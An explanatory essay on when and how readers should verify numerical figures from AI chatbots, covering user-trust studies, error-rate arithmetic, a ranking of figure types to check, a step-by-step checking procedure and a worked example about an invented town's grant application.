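Palod and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that written reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Most of the increase in acceptance was for correct answers, and with 25 people in each group, the rise of 2 to 5 percentage points for wrong answers could easily be chance. Still, people who saw the model's reasoning accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so the reasoning gave them little protection. People rejected wrong answers most often when they saw arguments on both sides, although that difference is also small for groups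 of this size.

Warnings that an answer may be wrong do not seem to reduce trust much, but the evidence is poor. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short texts about finance, medicine and AI, most of which carried a disclaimer. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5, but that includes the texts without a disclaimer, so it does not show what effect the disclaimers had.

Todkar also asked participants how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.40 out of 5 for a disclaimer in bold type at the end of the text, and 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer. Since a missing disclaimer can't influence anybody, the answers probably reflect little more than a habit of choosing the middle of the scale. One participant said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and so increased their confidence in it, but one comment isn't enough to tell how common that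 reaction is.

Marking the doubtful parts of an answer lowers trust. Some of Li and Aral's participants saw answers with low-confidence text highlighted in orange, while others saw answers that also had high-confidence text highlighted in green. Highlighting reduced trust and willingness to share the answers, whether it showed low or high confidence. Users who respond this way become more careful about the whole answer but no better at telling an accurate figure from an invented one.

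## Which figures should be checked, and how?

A figure is worth checking when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the cost of the mistake, is greater than the cost of the check. If p is the chance of an error, L the loss from relying on it and c the cost of checking, the rule is

p × L > c

The loss from a mistake and the effort of a check can both be measured in money or time. Claude Fable 5.2's error rate when answering from memory on AA-Omniscience, about 13%, can serve as p, the chance that a figure is wrong. For c, the effort of a check, we can use the two minutes or so that Illingworth (2026) says he spends asking for the original source in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*. Checking is then worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than 2/0.13, or about 15 minutes. A journalist who would have to publish a correction should check, but two friends settling an argument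 over dinner probably don't need to.

Only errors large enough to matter for the purpose count towards p. Both p and L are therefore higher for a journalist quoting Edinburgh Castle's official visitor count than for a tourist.

### How errors add up

An answer with several figures is more likely to contain a mistake than an answer with one. If each of n figures has the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

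1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of figures | 2% error rate each | 13% error rate each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 13% |
| 4 | 8% | 43% |
| 10 | 18% | 75% |
| 20 | 33% | 94% |

Errors in real answers probably cluster, so finding one wrong figure is a good reason to check the others in the same answer. In 2025, OpenAI published error rates for real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. Its o3 model got 12.7% of its claims wrong and made 7.7 correct claims per response, which implies about 8.8 claims in all. If the errors were independent, about 70% of responses would contain at least one. OpenAI found a major error in only 22%. That figure leaves out minor errors, which explains some of the gap, but the rest suggests that errors are concentrated in certain answers.

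Benchmark questions are unusually hard, so the error rate a reader encounters may be much lower than 13%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives the same warning about the company's factuality tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports a more typical rate, with at least one error in 6.2% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses to anonymised requests from real users. OpenAI notes that the rate per claim is far lower because most responses contain many claims. But the model could search the web and ran at its highest reasoning setting, and other models graded its responses. The test also covered all kinds of claims, not just figures.

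If 2% of the figures a model gives a reader are wrong, a two-minute check saves time on average only when a mistake would lose the reader more than 100 minutes. Someone who often asks the same kind of question can estimate the error rate by checking the first batch of answers. If thirty figures in a row are right, the error rate is probably below 10%.

### Which figures to check first

No study seems to have ranked figures by how much they need checking, so the order below is a judgement based on how often each kind is likely to be wrong and how much harm an error would usually do.

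| Rank | Kind of figure | Reason to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thresholds and doses | A small error can change a treatment or a legal duty |
| 2 | Figures about obscure subjects | The training text may have mentioned them once or never |
| 3 | Quantities that change over time | An old value can match a genuine source exactly |
| 4 | Percentages without a stated base | The reader can't tell what they are percentages of |
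| 5 | Figures the model calculated | The inputs, the method or the arithmetic may be wrong |
| 6 | Full dates | The day or month can be wrong even when the year is right |
| 7 | Trailing digits of long numbers | They are often ungrounded, but few purposes need them |

Trailing digits are the last thing to check only because an error in them is usually harmless. An auditor would put them near the top. A full date also matters more on a legal form than in a conversation about history.

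A percentage change is hard to interpret without the starting rate. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.2, it wrote that responses with errors were 30% less common than with the previous model, and marked the figure as relative. According to The Decoder, the rate fell from 8.8% to 6.2%, a drop of 2.6 percentage points. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who took the 30% as percentage points would overstate the improvement more than elevenfold.

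Figures seldom need checking if they appear in a great many texts, such as the year the Second World War ended, or are fixed definitions, such as the 2.54 centimetres in an inch. Rough sizes given only as background are usually safe too. Obscure figures about famous places, such as a castle's visitor count, still need checking.

### Do people check?

Most people say they check sometimes. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 3.9% said they never verified its answers and 1.4% said they always did. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 11% of participants said they never verified the information and 38% said they always did. The share who claim to always check evidently depends a lot on whom researchers ask and how they word the question.

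Many people already decide whether to check an answer based partly on what is at stake. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 38.9% said they checked when the subject was important or high-stakes, and 52.2% before passing information on to others. But some people wait until an answer looks suspicious. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* verified answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear to me".

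That habit works badly for figures, because a wrong one usually looks like a right one. Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops and environmental change. Claude wrote that the paper had shown that poetry improves memory by 27%. The study was qualitative, did not look at memory and contained no such number. Claude also gave the year as 2019 instead of 2018, and Illingworth noticed the errors only because the paper was his own.

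*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar result. Participants who saw a model's answers with no sign of its uncertainty did not check wrong answers reliably more often than right ones. When the display showed uncertainty about the answer as a whole, participants reported searching the internet for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. Even then, they did not search for about half of the wrong answers.

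In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify users' replies to 368,644 chatbot answers from real conversations, each containing a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in only 28.7% of the replies. The rate of checking may be higher, because the records don't include anything users looked up elsewhere.

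Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or another authority, while only 1.33% contained a web address. Their software for spotting such appeals was correct about two thirds of the time, so the first figure may be closer to 21%, and the saved records may have lost some links. Even so, a user who wants to check an "official figure" must often find the document first, which makes checking more work.

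People probably overstate how often they follow the links in chatbot answers. Press Gazette reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants looked at the citations for only about 10% of the answers that had any.

Knowing how chatbots work may help people check answers better, but not more often. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to verify an answer, while participants' knowledge of chatbots made no difference to whether they verified. But when the chatbot was wrong, participants who knew more about chatbots reached the right answer more often.

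### A checking procedure

The steps below go from cheapest to most laborious, and many figures need only the first one or two.

1. Decide how much precision the purpose needs. If a year will do, leave out the day and month, and if "about 48,000" will do, leave out the other digits. This often removes the part that is most likely to be wrong.
2. Open the source and find the figure in it. The name of an organisation is not enough, and neither is an unopened link. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed had followed links to websites that did not exist. The best source is whoever counted, measured or issued the figure. It helps to search the page for the digits both with and without commas.
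3. Confirm that the year, unit, place and definition match the question. Wei and colleagues found that some of their own test questions were ambiguous because they asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Either number could be copied perfectly and still be the wrong one.
4. Recompute any total, difference, rate or percentage, using inputs from the source instead of the model's.
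5. If there is no source, ask again in a new conversation, in different words and without mentioning the first figure. Treat disagreement as a warning, and keep only the part that the answers share.

Asking the model again comes last because it can't supply a fact the model is unable to recall. Kim and colleagues compared ways of correcting errors that persisted under every rewording of a question. Methods that brought in outside information corrected about a fifth of the persistent errors they flagged, while methods that used only the model itself corrected almost none. Two or three repetitions are also a weak test, since Kim and colleagues needed about ten rewordings to tell persistent errors from unstable ones reliably.

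In Warren and colleagues' survey, the most common check was looking up more information online, followed by reviewing the sources the chatbot provided. Comparing several chatbots and asking a chatbot to rate its own confidence were the least common.

### Checking one paragraph

Suppose a volunteer is writing a grant application for the library in Harnby, the invented town, and asks a chatbot to describe the place. It answers:

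> Harnby received its town charter on 14 March 1846. At the last census it had 48,317 inhabitants, 11% more than at the previous census. Its library lends about 200,000 books a year.

The form asks for the town's population, its growth and the number of library loans, while the charter is only background. If any of these three figures is wrong, the funder will return the application and she will lose a day's work, about 480 minutes. Even at a 2% error rate, the expected loss is 9.6 minutes per figure, so a two-minute check of each is worthwhile.

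She starts with the date. She needs only the town's rough age, so the decade is enough. The chatbot named no source and a quick search finds none, so she asks twice more in new conversations and gets 2 June 1846 and 9 September 1848. The day, month and year are all unreliable, but the three answers agree on the 1840s. They could all be wrong, but an error here would do her very little harm.

She checks the population by searching the census table for 48,317, which isn't there. The table lists 48,261 people for the town of Harnby and 61,904 for the district of the same name. The form is for the town's population, so she uses 48,261.

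The chatbot didn't say which population the 11% is a percentage of, so she recomputes it. The previous census counted 43,091 people in the town, so the increase is 48,261 − 43,091 = 5,170. Dividing that by the earlier population gives 12.0%. Dividing it by the later one gives 10.7%, which is probably how the chatbot arrived at 11%.

The loans figure looks modest because it is rounded, but it is the most misleading of the four. The library's annual reports list 203,450 loans for 2019 and 141,200 for last year. The chatbot's number was right once, and rounding it did nothing to bring it up to date. The reports also count DVDs along with books, so "lends books" is wrong too. She writes:

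> Harnby has been a town since the 1840s. At the last census it had 48,261 inhabitants, 12% more than at the previous one. Its library made 141,200 loans last year.

The whole job takes her about ten minutes. A real answer would usually contain fewer mistakes than this one, but she could not have told from the first version which figures were correct.

### When a check can fail

Repeated answers can agree and still be wrong, because some errors recur on every run. A second model can help, but it may share the first one's mistakes. In Masimov and colleagues' audit of cardiology answers, GPT-4.1-mini wrongly flagged a claim that agreed with the guidelines in 235 cases. The stronger GPT-5.4 judged the same claims against the same passages and repeated the mistake in 113 of those cases (48%). Both models come from OpenAI, so models from different companies might share fewer errors.

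Disagreement between the two models was more informative. Among the claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted, the internist found errors in 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed and 2 of the 89 that GPT-5.4 also accepted. The counts are small, but a person with limited time should probably start with the claims on which the models disagree.

An automatic check can also miss most of what it is looking for, even with the right documents to hand. A single run of Masimov and colleagues' checker caught only 36% to 41% of the 59 confirmed errors, depending on the search setup. Three runs together caught 71% to 80%. The true rates are probably lower, because the researchers could count only errors that some run had flagged. If a check catches a share d of errors, the cost rule becomes

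p × d × L > c

If a check catches 40% of errors (d = 40%), spending two minutes checking a figure with a 13% chance of error saves time on average only if a mistake would waste more than about 38 minutes. However, software can repeat a check cheaply. Masimov and colleagues paid less than two cents per question for each run.

People also make mistakes when they check figures. When Wei and colleagues checked 1,000 SimpleQA answers, they found six that contradicted the source cited by the person answering. Pasting the figure from the source beside the model's version makes such mistakes less likely.

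Reputable sources also conflict, for example over the date Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Sometimes both are right. Wei and colleagues found that a question about which year an exhibition displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce had two correct answers, 2014 and 2015. If two good sources give different days in the same month, a writer can state only the month. If the exact day matters, the writer can give one date and name the source for it.
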